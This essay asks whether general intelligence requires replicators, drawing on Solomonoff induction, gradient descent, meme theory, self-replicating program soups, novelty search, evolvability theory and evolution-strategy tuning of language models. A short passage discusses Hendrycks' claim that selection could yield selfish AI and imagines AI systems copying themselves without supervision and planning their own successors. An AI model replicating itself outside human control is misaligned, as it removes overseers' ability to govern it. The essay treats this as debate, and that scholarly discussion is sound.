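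The same question of how much computation is needed underlies a dispute about whether Solomonoff's method is sound. In *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, Nielson and Elton (2021) consider two of its problems fatal. The first, the "grain of truth" problem, is that a reasoner can't arrive at the truth if its starting list of hypotheses leaves the truth out. The second is the problem of old evidence. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein explained it with general relativity, and most physicists count that explanation in the theory's favour. But a Bayesian who had already taken the oddity into account could not use it again to raise the probability of a theory that arrived later.

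For support, Nielson and Elton cite an earlier paper by Hutter, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). Yet Hutter claims that Solomonoff's theory essentially solves or avoids the problem of old evidence. Solomonoff's ideal reasoner has every theory on its list from the beginning, so general relativity would have been on it before anyone measured Mercury's orbit. The grain of truth problem also disappears, as long as the world is computable. Both problems come back for any reasoner that can't handle the whole list and has to think of theories as it goes along, which includes every reasoner that anyone could build. So Nielson and Elton are right about real minds, but Hutter has a good answer for the ideal one.

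A complete list doesn't meet another of Deutsch's objections, which is that an AGI must be able to change its goals. He thinks objectives are ideas too, and that people create and improve them as they think. AIXI maximises a reward supplied from outside and has no way to reject that reward, so it isn't an AGI as Deutsch understands the term. But neither is a population of replicators that a programmer selects by a fixed test, such as the programs that learn to make a robot walk. Hackethal's pool does better here, since nobody sets a goal for it. The drawback is that nothing in the pool tests whether an idea is true.

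### How gradient descent works

Most current AI systems learn by gradient descent rather than by listing programs or breeding them. Gradient descent adjusts a system's parameters in small steps in the direction that most reduces its measured error. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model this way to predict text can be viewed as a computationally feasible approximation to Solomonoff's method. If so, gradient descent is relevant to whether a computationally feasible theory of intelligence needs replicators.

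For a system with one parameter θ, each step follows this rule:

new θ = old θ − η × slope

The slope is how fast the error rises as θ increases, and η sets the size of the steps. If the slope is negative, increasing θ would reduce the error, so the rule increases θ.

Suppose a program predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance by a price per kilometre, θ. Its only data is one journey, in which 2 km cost £6. The error is the square of the difference between the prediction and the fare, (2θ − 6)², and its slope is 8θ − 24. The program starts with a price of £1 and a step size of 0.05. The slope at that price is −16, so the new price is 1 + 0.05 × 16, or £1.80.

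| | Start | After one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per km (£) | 1.00 | 1.80 | 2.28 | 2.57 |
| Squared error | 16 | 5.76 | 2.07 | 0.75 |
| Slope | −16 | −9.6 | −5.76 | −3.46 |

Each step closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap, and after ten steps the price is within about a penny of £3. A large language model has billions of parameters and far more data, but each parameter changes by a rule of this general kind.

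The program holds one price at a time and overwrites it, so there are no replicators. It is less clear whether there is variation and selection. The price changes, and better prices tend to replace worse ones, but the changes are not blind in Campbell's sense, because the slope gives the direction of each change before the program has tried anything.

The program also keeps each new price without testing it. If the step size were 0.3, the first step would take the price from £1 to £5.80 and raise the error from 16 to about 31, and the program would keep the worse price. The padlock solver who feels how many dials are right would have turned the dial back.

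One could argue that gradient descent involves selection, because you could estimate the slope by comparing variants. You would try prices of £1 and £1.01, whose errors are 16 and 15.84, and move towards the better one. That would be variation and selection with two candidates. Calculus gives the same information without trying the second price, so gradient descent does the same job without making variants to compare. Whether to call this selection seems to me mostly a matter of taste.

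### Whether machine learning is conjecture and refutation

Nielson and Elton argue that most AI algorithms, including gradient descent, work by selection and are forms of what they call universal Darwinism. Their general recipe is to start with a problem, conjecture solutions, measure how well they work, keep the better ones, and repeat. They do not require the conjectures to be random, and they explicitly do without replicators and inheritance. If they are right, machine learning supports Campbell and Popper but not Hackethal.

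They describe deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as two nested loops. The inner loop measures the error, calculates its slope and updates the parameters, repeating until the error stops falling. The outer loop tries different starting points and settings, such as the step size. The outer loop fits their description better, because someone who tries step sizes of 0.3 and 0.05 on the taxi problem, sees the first fail and keeps the second has varied and selected in the ordinary sense.

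Nielson and Elton also looked for cases that don't fit. The best one they found is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. A program can do this by gradient descent or by solving the normal equations. For the taxi journey, the solution is the distance times the fare, divided by the distance squared, or 12 / 4 = 3. This takes one step, without improving on an earlier price or rejecting a rival one. If the price of £3 is knowledge when gradient descent finds it, it must also be knowledge when the formula gives it.

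The example shows that a method without variation or selection can produce the same result as one that arguably has both. Nielson and Elton add that the normal equations quickly require too much computation as problems grow, so people tend to prefer gradient descent. They conclude that one advantage of variation and selection may be to make large problems feasible. Like the claim that survived Deutsch's objection, this one is about the amount of computation required.

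Vaden Masrani, who works in machine learning and shares Nielson's admiration for Popper, criticised the paper in *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*. He thinks universal Darwinism is a metaphor rather than an algorithm, because no one can program an instruction like "start with a problem". He proposes asking whether an implementation of the theory would differ from the algorithms it is supposed to generalise, since if it wouldn't, the theory has only renamed them.

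To show how loose the recipe is, Masrani applies it to one of the paper's own counterexamples, the naive Bayes classifier, which sorts items into categories, such as spam and ordinary email, by calculating a score for each category and choosing the highest. The classifier fits the recipe once Masrani redescribes the categories as conjectures, the scores as measurements and the highest-scoring category as the survivor. By the same standard, AIXI would be Darwinian too, because it chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

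This criticism is strong, but it doesn't remove all the exceptions. Masrani redescribed how the classifier sorts a new email, which involves comparing categories. Before that, the classifier has to learn how often each word appears in spam, which it can do just by counting. Neither counting nor the taxi fare formula involves rival candidates.

Masrani also accuses the paper of circularity. It defines creating knowledge as improving variants by this process, so its conclusion that the process creates knowledge is true by definition. In a reply that Masrani added in 2023, Nielson said he had been trying to test Campbell's theory and thought he had refuted it. He blamed his own wording for giving a different impression. Elton agreed with the criticisms and accepted that the framework was still too general to yield any interesting claims. He had hoped it would be a step towards an alternative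 to treating every intelligent system as an approximation of AIXI.

Masrani's account of machine learning comes from Popper, who imagined an "inductive machine" that observes metal balls rolling past. The machine can distinguish steel from copper, recognise colours, count and calculate averages. If steel balls always come in threes, it can find that pattern. But it succeeds only because its builder gave it detectors and counters suited to the regularities in its small world. Popper argued that induction can't establish whether a world is suitable for such a machine.

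Masrani thinks machine learning works for the same reason, since people choose data that contain simple patterns. On this view, the programmer had already decided that fares depend on distance, so the taxi program didn't discover it. An AGI would have to make such decisions itself, and neither Popper's machine nor the formula that gives £3 in a single step shows how.

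## Replicators outside the single mind

The taxi program's designer probably learned from other people that fares depend on distance, using a brain that genes had built. So a design that contains no replicators can still depend on replicators in the culture that supplies a mind's ideas or in the process that produces minds. Several writers treat replicators as central to intelligence in one of these two ways.

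### Deutsch on imitation

Deutsch thinks creativity evolved because it let people copy one another, not because inventing things was useful, as most people assume. Our ancestors were making clothes and campfires before anatomically modern humans existed, and their genes didn't contain the knowledge of how to do it. Each generation learned by imitating the one before.

This kind of imitation is harder than it sounds. If a woman lighting a fire brushes a fly off her face and kneels with her back to the wind, a child copying her has to guess that the wind matters and the fly doesn't. Deutsch thinks apes copy using inborn tricks that work only for fairly simple behaviour. In his older essay for Taking Children Seriously, he says that nobody can see the ideas in another person's brain, and that different brains probably store ideas in different codes. People therefore have to reconstruct each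 meme for themselves, using other people's behaviour as a clue.

Deutsch's main evidence is the slow pace of change in prehistory. If early people had used their creativity to innovate, each invention would have made others possible and progress would have accelerated. Instead, almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years, so in a typical generation nobody gained anything from innovation. Natural selection can't favour an ability for benefits that nobody receives. Everyone did benefit from skills that earlier generations had preserved, so he concludes that this benefit drove the evolution of the brain.

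The argument's weak step is inferring a lack of useful innovation from a lack of lasting progress. A hunter who works out where a wounded animal has gone has solved a new problem and eats that night, but leaves nothing for archaeologists to find. Creativity could have been useful in this way in every generation without improving technology. Small populations might also explain the stasis. The writer Matt Ridley stresses that larger populations progress faster, though Deutsch replies that population has never been the biggest factor, citing ancient Athens as an example.

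Even if Deutsch is right, memes explain why creativity evolved but not how it works. On his account, complex memes can't spread until minds can guess what other people are doing, so the guessing can't itself consist of memes passing between people. He also says most ideas in a brain are variants the brain has made for itself, sometimes over thousands of cycles of variation and selection. This leaves open whether those cycles involve copying, which is what Hackethal and Hoeppner disagree about.

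### Blackmore's second replicator

The psychologist Susan Blackmore argues for a stronger claim in *The Power of the Meme Meme* (The Skeptic, 1997), that memes created human minds just as surely as genes created human bodies. She imagines far more memes than people's brains have room for and asks which ones will get passed on. People hum a catchy tune more often than a dull one, so more people hear it, and catchy tunes accumulate. She thinks this also explains why we find it so hard to stop thinking and why we talk so much. When she writes that memes "want" something, she means only that memes with a certain effect survive more often than those without it.

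Blackmore's most ambitious example is the size of the human brain. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of our weight but uses about 20 per cent of our energy, and it is three times as big as the brain of an ape our size. She suggests that early hominids first gained the ability to imitate for ordinary biological reasons. Useful skills such as making pots then spread by imitation, and people with larger brains were better at copying them. Once most of the group could make pots, anyone who couldn't learn was at a disadvantage, so genes for larger brains spread. Larger brains could hold more memes, which increased the advantage of having a large brain.

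She prefers this to purely genetic explanations partly because of a computer simulation in which a 2 per cent advantage let one population eliminate another in under a thousand years. She asks why our advantage is so large if such a small one is enough. But people compete mainly with other people, so if a slightly larger brain helps in every generation, brains can keep growing long after the species has surpassed its rivals, whether or not memes are responsible.

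Blackmore's explanation of why we can't stop thinking also doesn't account for thoughts that people didn't copy from anyone. She counts only what people acquire by imitation as a meme, but many of the thoughts that keep people awake are about their own affairs, such as whether they locked the back door. She could reply that the words they think in are memes, which is true, but then memes supply the material for thinking and something else does the thinking.

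Her account starts with creatures that can already imitate, so it assumes the ability that Deutsch considers the hard part. It does support a more modest claim about AGI. A machine that knew nothing of human culture would have to rediscover arithmetic and metalworking by itself, so in practice its designers would probably give it a great many memes. The machine would then depend on replicators outside it, but it could read an entire library without ever passing anything on.

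### Gabora's objection to memes

Gabora (2004), in *Ideas Are Not Replicators but Minds Are*, denies that memes are replicators. She uses a standard from the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed that a self-reproducing system follows a set of instructions to build an offspring and also copies those instructions, without interpreting them, so that the offspring can reproduce too. DNA meets this standard, but a musical score doesn't, because it tells musicians how to play a piece, not how to make another score. Gabora thinks ideas also lack instructions for assembling themselves, and compares their transmission to that of a radio signal.

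She does think that a whole worldview, a person's connected network of ideas, is a primitive replicator. Her model is the biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory of the origin of life. Suppose molecule A speeds up the formation of B, B speeds up the formation of C, and C speeds up the formation of A. None of them copies itself, but together they make more of all three. If a droplet containing them splits, each half can keep making them as long as it has at least one of each. Similarly, one memory in a mind brings up another. Children pick up fragments of other people's worldviews and connect them until they have worldviews of their own, which resemble those of their parents and teachers.

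Gabora is stricter with ideas than with worldviews. Dawkins requires only that an active replicator be copied and affect how often it is copied, and a catchy tune can do both without containing any instructions. But Gabora accepts very inaccurate copying of worldviews. Suppose a girl has a Catholic mother, an atheist father and a Marxist teacher she admires. If the girl's worldview is a copy of all three of theirs, "copy" means little more than "result of influence".

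Her theory also gives no reason to put replicators inside a single mind. She suggests that abstract thought began when remindings became so frequent that every memory could lead to every other. That requires many connections within one network, but it doesn't require that network to produce another. A castaway who never met another person again would keep their worldview and go on thinking with it.

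Gabora later moved further from Dawkins, arguing in *How a Generation Was Misled About Natural Selection* (2011) that culture doesn't evolve by natural selection, because people deliberately change ideas between learning them and passing them on. In her view, these changes happen so much faster than selection that they swamp it. Lewontin's conditions don't restrict where variation comes from, so selection can still occur when people vary their ideas on purpose. But Gabora may be right that selection explains little. If a cook makes forty deliberate improvements to a recipe before giving it to a friend, the later competition between recipes probably has little to do with why it tastes good.

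### Self-copying programs from random code

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, sees replicators as part of the process that produces minds. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, presents the history of intelligence as the history of life. In a process he calls symbiosis, simple replicators repeatedly joined into larger ones that could reproduce only as a whole, and the parts then specialised. In his view, the larger wholes predicted their surroundings better, which helped them survive. He sees AI as the latest such merger, between people and machines.

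The book draws on an experiment about how replication might begin. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. They used a tiny programming language in which only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. A program and its data occupy the same memory, so a running program can rewrite itself or its neighbour. In each round, or epoch, the computer did the following:

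1. Pair up programs at random.
2. Join each pair end to end and run the result for a limited number of steps.
3. Split it back into two programs, with whatever changes had occurred, and return both to the "soup".

Random mutation also changed some bytes at a low rate. Although nothing rewarded programs for what they did, programs that copied themselves over their neighbours took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. The takeover can be quick, since a single replicator would fill the soup in 17 epochs if every copy overwrote one other program per epoch.

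The researchers tested whether chance alone had produced the replicators. When they planted one working replicator, it took over within 128 epochs in 22 per cent of runs. Without a planted replicator, only 3 in 1,000 runs showed a takeover by then, so replicators were rarely there from the start. With no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings, about half of the long runs still ended in a takeover. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other.

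A follow-up from the same team at Google changes that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test that detects a self-replicator directly, so they could separate its first appearance from its spread. They then compared the soup with generating random programs one after another.

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first self-replicator |
|---|---|
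| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup wrote shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| As above, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so a program that writes each byte it reads 64 places further on will copy itself exactly onto its neighbour. Random generation found replicators more slowly than the soup when every byte was equally likely, but faster with a favourable mix of bytes. The researchers took one such mix from what the soup was writing and designed two better ones by hand. Knierim and colleagues concluded that interaction is not an especially powerful way to find replicators. Replicators still need interaction to spread, because a program can't overwrite one it never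 meets.

These experiments show that replicators can appear without anyone designing or rewarding them, at least in a suitable environment and a suitable language. Two of the ten instructions in the language used here copy a byte. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no replicators arise in SUBLEQ, another simple language, even after billions of executions.

We learn much less about intelligence from the experiments. The soup resembles the test that Hackethal's theory needs, because it contains things that copy themselves and has no built-in check for truth. Programs that could copy themselves took over. The researchers saw rival replicators compete for space, but they report nothing like one program criticising another. In fairness to Hackethal, the programs had no outside world to be right or wrong about.

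Agüera y Arcas also believes that AI is already general, because a model trained to predict text can attempt any task that someone can describe. If he is right, generality came from learning to predict, which large language models do by gradient descent. He can still say that replicators produced the people who wrote the text, but that makes replicators part of the models' history, which may not explain how the models work.

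### Whether a theory of intelligence needs its history

As the example of the heart showed, genes can build an organ that doesn't itself work by evolution. Whether a theory of intelligence must include replicators therefore depends on what it is a theory of. If it explains how intelligence first arose on Earth, it must include them. Every AGI may also owe its existence to replicators, because its designers, or their designers, will have evolved. But teapots also exist because their makers evolved, and a theory of teapots doesn't need genetics, so this ancestry alone doesn't show that a theory of AGI must include replicators.

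A more serious argument is that only an evolutionary process can find a design as complicated as a general intelligence, so the way intelligence arose is also the only practical way to build it. The computer scientist Jeff Clune comes close to this in proposing that researchers build an "AI-generating algorithm", which would start simple and learn how to produce general AI. The algorithm would learn the AI system's structure and learning methods, and generate the environments in which the system learns. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Clune contrasts this with the usual approach, in which people invent the parts of an intelligent machine and then try to fit dozens or hundreds of them together.

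Clune points out that such a process has worked once, when Darwinian evolution started with simple replicators and eventually produced the human mind. He calls this an "existence proof". It shows that the process can work but not that it is likely to, since nobody would be here to discuss it if it had failed on Earth. Evolution also took an enormous amount of computation, so he wants to find out which of its features mattered and leave out the rest, which might include copying.

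He thinks his approach is more likely to produce general AI first, but he is very uncertain and expects that building the parts by hand could also succeed. If it did, replicators in the process of development would be unnecessary. His proposal is useful to both sides because researchers could run such algorithms many times under different conditions and see which conditions are needed for intelligence to arise. They could, for instance, compare a version that copies its successful systems with one that only revises a single system. Deutsch would object to part of this, because he says that evolving an AGI from a virtual population of ape-like AIs would, if it succeeded, be the most immoral experiment in history, since we don't know how to do it without causing vast suffering.

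Evolution's endless production of new forms has inspired another claim, that superhuman AI must be open-ended. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended if, roughly, it keeps producing things that are both novel (they surprise an observer) and learnable (the observer can learn from them). A mathematician who keeps proving interesting theorems meets both conditions. Radio static isn't learnable because it is unpredictable and teaches the observer nothing, while a metronome is easy to learn but never surprising.

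This definition of open-endedness doesn't require replicators, because it concerns what a system produces, not how it produces it. Hughes and colleagues propose to reach superhuman intelligence by building on foundation models, large models trained on huge amounts of data. A single system that kept revising one body of theory could qualify as open-ended without copying anything. A population of replicators might also qualify, as life on Earth seems to. So one can accept that open-endedness is essential and still regard replicators as one possible source of it.

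### How far AI development is natural selection

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that when companies keep some AI systems and drop others, the process meets Lewontin's conditions and will therefore tend to produce selfish systems. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich agree that the process meets these conditions but reply that they are very easy to meet. Dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient dogs.

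In Godfrey-Smith's framework, processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. AI development differs from typical biological evolution in most of them. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors, whereas animals inherit nearly all their genes from their parents. Engineers can redesign a large part of a system at once, and they have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. They also decide which systems to release and which to abandon. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed with other models.

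One objection is that engineers' selection might be effectively blind because they don't understand the inner workings of their systems. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders selected animals deliberately for centuries without knowing about DNA. Their choices sometimes had unexpected results, but they still chose which animals reproduced.

Boudry and Friederich conclude that talk of selfish replicators is most useful when no intelligent agent is doing the selecting. Cocker spaniels, for example, have floppy ears because breeders like them. It isn't false to say that the dogs' genes get themselves copied by producing ears that people find cute, but it adds nothing to that explanation. This counts against making replicators central to an account of how companies develop AI, since the developers' aims and knowledge explain most of what happens.

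That could change if AI systems began copying themselves without supervision. Copying errors or deliberate changes might then produce variants that competed for computing time and money, and how well the variants copied themselves would help explain which traits survived. But selection might not stay blind for long, because a system that understood its own design could plan its successors.

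## Whether populations search better than single learners

An AGI might need replicators in practice even if it could do without them in principle. Defenders of replicators can argue that only a population of competing copies could search the enormous space of possible ideas in a reasonable time.

### What a population adds

Suppose a puzzle has ten stages that people must solve in order, and each person has a one-in-ten chance of solving their next stage each day. One person working alone takes 100 days on average. If 100 people work separately, the quickest usually finishes after about 42 days. But if everybody copies the leader's work each evening, somebody almost always solves the next stage the following day, and the group finishes in about ten days. The leader's work is then a replicator, because its quality determines how many people copy it.

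So copying can save a group a great deal of time. A single machine that could make 100 attempts a day would also finish in ten days while storing only its latest solution, so copying wouldn't help it. The group has to copy because different members make the attempts.

Populations also allow recombination, or building a new candidate from parts of two others. For example, two partial solutions to a twenty-position code might each be right in the ten positions that the other gets wrong. If a child takes each position from either parent at random, it gets ten right on average, which is no improvement. But about one child in 48 gets fifteen or more right, and selection can keep that child. Changing one position at a time would take at least five successful steps to reach fifteen. A learner that knew which positions were right in each solution could combine them perfectly at the first attempt,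 so recombination is most useful when the only feedback is a total score.

### Rewarding novelty in a maze

A population might also help when the goal is misleading. To escape from a Chinese finger trap, you have to push your fingers together, which seems to trap them more tightly. A search that kept only steps that looked like progress would go on pulling, much as the Logic Theorist missed roundabout proofs. In *Abandoning Objectives*, the computer scientists Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested the remedy of ignoring the goal and rewarding whatever was new.

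A simulated robot had a fixed time to get through a maze. A small neural network steered it, using six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that gave the rough direction of the goal. An evolutionary method called NEAT bred the networks. NEAT starts with a population of simple networks, lets the highest-scoring ones reproduce with mutation and recombination, and gradually adds nodes and connections.

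Lehman and Stanley compared two ways of scoring the robots. One rewarded progress, so a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. The other rewarded novelty, regardless of where the goal was. A robot's novelty score was the average squared distance from its final position to the nearest final positions of other robots, including an archive of the most novel ones so far. As a control, they ran NEAT with random scores.

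Both mazes had dead ends that led close to the goal. In the hard maze, the search had to pass through robots that finished much further from the goal before it could find one that reached it.

| | Novelty | Progress | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved out of 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Medium maze, average robots tested before success | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze, runs solved out of 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
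| Hard maze with two outer walls removed, runs solved out of 100 | 5 | 2 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress did no better than scoring the robots at random. Novelty search still found solutions with a crude score that could distinguish only 16 regions of the maze, after testing about 117,000 robots on average. The search did much worse, solving 11 of 40 runs, when the score treated all robots that finished equally far from the goal as the same, even if they were in different parts of the maze.

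The last row of the table shows a risk of building a mind this way. With the outer walls gone, a robot could score as novel by wandering off in a slightly different direction from its predecessors, without learning anything about the maze. The space of ideas is also unbounded, so a mind that valued ideas only for being new could produce endless variations on nonsense.

### Whether copying solved the maze

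Lehman and Stanley kept NEAT's settings the same and changed only whether it rewarded novelty or progress, so it copied, mutated and recombined networks in the same way in both cases. The 37 runs that failed in the hard maze therefore also used a population of replicators, and copying can't explain why rewarding novelty succeeded where rewarding progress failed.

Every version of the experiment used copying, so it doesn't show that copying was unnecessary. Lehman and Stanley think populations suit novelty search because their members naturally cover a wide range of behaviour. This is plausible, because a single network that kept changing to reach somewhere new might go down one corridor and lose the skills it needed for another.

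But a single learner could guard against this with a good memory. The archive is a kind of memory, since it records where robots have been so that the search doesn't reward the same discovery twice. It can be small. When Lehman and Stanley limited it to 250 entries, the size of the population, novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs. A learner with such an archive could also store its old networks, return to one when it got stuck, and revise it. To find out how much the population contributed, somebody would have to give this learner the same number of attempts and see whether it solved the maze as often.

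### What can evolve in Valiant's model

Mathematics can rule out some advantages that experiments leave open. In 2007 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model of what evolution can achieve in a realistic time. In this model, a genome determines a yes-or-no response to every condition an organism might meet, and each condition has an ideal response. The genome's performance is the share of conditions in which its response is ideal minus the share in which it isn't. Each generation works roughly like this:

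1. The current genome produces a limited pool of mutants.
2. Each mutant meets a limited sample of conditions, which gives an estimate of its performance.
3. One of the best performers becomes the next genome.

A class of ideal behaviours is "evolvable" if this process reliably gets close to any of them in a number of generations that doesn't explode as the problem grows. (Formally, the number must be polynomial in the size of the problem, so doubling the size multiplies it by no more than some fixed factor.)

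The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that what can evolve in this model is exactly what a restricted class of algorithms, called correlational statistical query algorithms, can learn. Such an algorithm can propose a rule and receive an estimate of how well the rule's answers match the ideal ones, but it has no access to individual examples.

This is a serious restriction. Suppose twenty switches control a light, which is on whenever an odd number of the switches in some secret group are up. There are about a million possible groups. If you guess the wrong group, your predictions will be right for exactly half of all settings, even if you are wrong about only one switch. Selection would therefore not favour a genome that encoded a nearly correct guess over one that encoded any other wrong guess. But someone who recorded individual settings and whether the light was on for each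 could work out the group by algebra after about 22 random observations.

Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, notes that Valiant found rules of this kind, called parities, impossible to evolve in his model even when all settings are equally common. Feldman later showed that linear separators, which add up weighted evidence and compare the total with a threshold, are also impossible to evolve if evolution has to cope with conditions of any frequency. Ordinary learning algorithms can find linear separators efficiently from examples. Gradient descent on the average error also struggles with the switches, so the switch example favours learning from individual cases rather than gradient descent in particular.

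*Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011) points out that an algorithm that receives random examples of the ideal behaviour can simulate any evolutionary process in Valiant's model. Any problem that is feasible for evolution in this model is therefore also feasible for such a learner. This is strong evidence against the practical claim, but it doesn't quite refute it, because "feasible" here allows one method to be a million times slower than another, and a mind that creates new explanations has no teacher to supply examples of the right ones.

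### What recombination adds

Valiant's model is asexual and carries forward one genome at a time, so a defender could say that it leaves out what makes populations powerful. Kanade extended it to sexual reproduction, and *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) sets out his result. Two genomes can now produce descendants together, and the corresponding learner has many processors that ask their questions at the same time and then share the answers. If that learner needs T rounds of questions, evolution with recombination needs at most about this many generations:

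T × log²(n/ε)

Here *n* is the size of the problem, ε is the final error, and the formula leaves out a constant factor.

Suppose a learner must settle a thousand separate questions, such as whether each of a thousand features matters. One processor takes a thousand rounds, but a thousand processors working in parallel can finish in one. If the number of questions rises to a million, the single processor takes a thousand times as long. Enough processors in parallel still take one round, and the bound on the number of generations a population with recombination needs rises no more than fourfold.

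The best mathematical argument for populations shows that recombination can save an enormous number of generations by doing more work in each one. A single processor could do the same calculations one after another, so recombination doesn't reduce the total work. Saving generations helps animals, which have to wait for each one, but an engineer who pays for every calculation cares about the total.

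### The cost of blind steps

Blind variation also uses calculations inefficiently. In a system with *n* parameters, the gradient is one direction in an *n*-dimensional space, and gradient descent moves directly down it, while a mutation moves in a random direction. If the random step has length 1, the squares of its *n* components add up to 1, so each square is 1/*n* on average and a typical component has length 1/√*n*. Only one such component lies along the gradient, and the rest of the step is sideways movement.

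About a tenth of a random step is useful with 100 parameters, compared with 0.00003 of it with a billion. Half of all random steps go uphill, so the system has to test each one to find out whether to take it or reverse it.

Testing many random directions and combining the results improves the step, but slowly. Measuring the slope in *k* random directions captures about *k*/*n* of the gradient's squared length. The combined step therefore has about √(*k*/*n*) of its length along the gradient, as long as *k* is much smaller than *n*.

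| Random trials per step | Part of the step along the gradient, with a billion parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 |
| 30 | 0.00017 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.03 |

Calculating the exact gradient takes only a few times as much computation as running the system once. A million trials therefore take hundreds of thousands of times more computation than the gradient, and the step they produce is still 97 per cent worse than a step of the same length straight down the gradient.

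This is a problem for any theory in which new ideas come from unguided copying errors. But the comparison assumes that a gradient exists. If a small change in the parameters either has no effect on the score or makes it jump, there is no useful gradient to calculate. Nobody knows how to calculate a gradient that leads from "stones sink" to a better theory of sinking either. In such cases, trying things may be the only option.

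### Tuning language models by evolution

For years, most researchers thought blind search would not work for large language models. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million parameters, and a 2019 analysis found that the work needed to explore a system's parameters grew with the square of their number.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, obtained good results with a population of 30. They adjusted existing language models of between half a billion and 8 billion parameters using an evolution strategy, a method that dates from the 1960s. Each round works as follows:

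1. Make 30 altered versions of the model by adding small random numbers to all its parameters.
2. Score each version on the task.
3. Change the original model by a weighted average of the 30 alterations, with positive weights for those that scored above average and negative weights for the others.

The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with PPO and GRPO, two standard forms of reinforcement learning that let the model try many answers and then use gradient descent to make the successful ones more likely. Every method evaluated the same number of training questions. The table shows the percentage of Countdown problems solved by each model, for some of the models.

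| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO, 30 answers per question | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy did best on all seven models tested, although it used the same settings for every model, while the other methods were tuned separately for each one.

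This result is compatible with the calculation above, which implies that with 30 trials and 7 billion parameters, less than a ten-thousandth of each step should lie along the gradient. That calculation compares blind steps with an exact gradient, which neither method had here. Reinforcement learning has to estimate the gradient from a limited number of answers, and the estimate can be very noisy when each answer is scored only at the end.

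It is also possible that few of the 7 billion dimensions matter. Qiu and colleagues suggest this to explain why a small population was enough, but they didn't test it. A language model that has already learned arithmetic and English may need only a modest adjustment to do well at Countdown. If its score depended on 1,000 directions, sideways movement in all the others wouldn't lower it. Within those 1,000 directions, 30 trials would put about √(30/1,000), or 0.17, of the step along the gradient. In that case, the result shows that blind search can finish training a model after gradient descent has done most of the training.

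Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, also trained a language model from scratch. Their method, EGGROLL, makes very large populations practical by building each alteration from a few short lists of numbers. In its simplest form, altering a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters takes 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

They used populations of between 2 and 1,048,576 to train a small language model that works only with whole numbers, which makes it hard to train by gradient descent. A population of 2 did much worse than the larger ones. The largest reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for a conventional model trained by gradient descent on batches of the same size, but used about 180 times as much processor time. The two models had different designs, so the lower error doesn't show that evolution was the better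 method, but the extra processor time fits the scaling argument.

EGGROLL was more competitive at adjusting existing models. With the same hardware and time, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 35 per cent on Countdown when trained with EGGROLL and 23 per cent with GRPO. Sarkar and colleagues chose a type of model that needs little memory while running, which let EGGROLL process 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. On the more common transformer models, the two methods performed about equally well. Part of EGGROLL's advantage therefore probably comes from how well it fits the hardware, though this is still useful in practice.

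Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, found that EGGROLL loses very little by using alterations that take less computation than fully random ones. For parameter tables 4,096 wide, they calculated that its estimates vary only 0.098 per cent more, assuming the score changes roughly in proportion to the parameters. EGGROLL tests every alteration together with its opposite. Kaya and Hashemi replaced these two tests with one and compared the methods in fourteen settings, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Given equal time, the one-test version did significantly better in eleven settings and significantly worse in none.

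### Whether an evolution strategy contains replicators

These results give little support to the practical claim, because the altered models are hardly replicators. In the taxi program, an evolution strategy starting from a price of £1 per kilometre might test £1.10 and £0.90, but it would use them only to estimate a slope. Their squared errors are 14.44 and 17.64, and the difference of −3.20 over a gap of 0.20 gives a slope of −16. The next price is therefore £1.80, the same as with gradient descent.

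The better variant, £1.10, didn't survive, and neither did the other. The program used both to choose a direction, then moved to a third price. Likewise, none of Qiu and colleagues' 30 altered models has offspring. The original model is the only parent of the next 30, and it gets 30 altered versions every round however well it performs. Its features don't affect how often the method copies it, so it isn't an active replicator in Dawkins's sense. Lewontin's looser conditions aren't met either, because no variant has descendants that resemble it more than they resemble its rivals.

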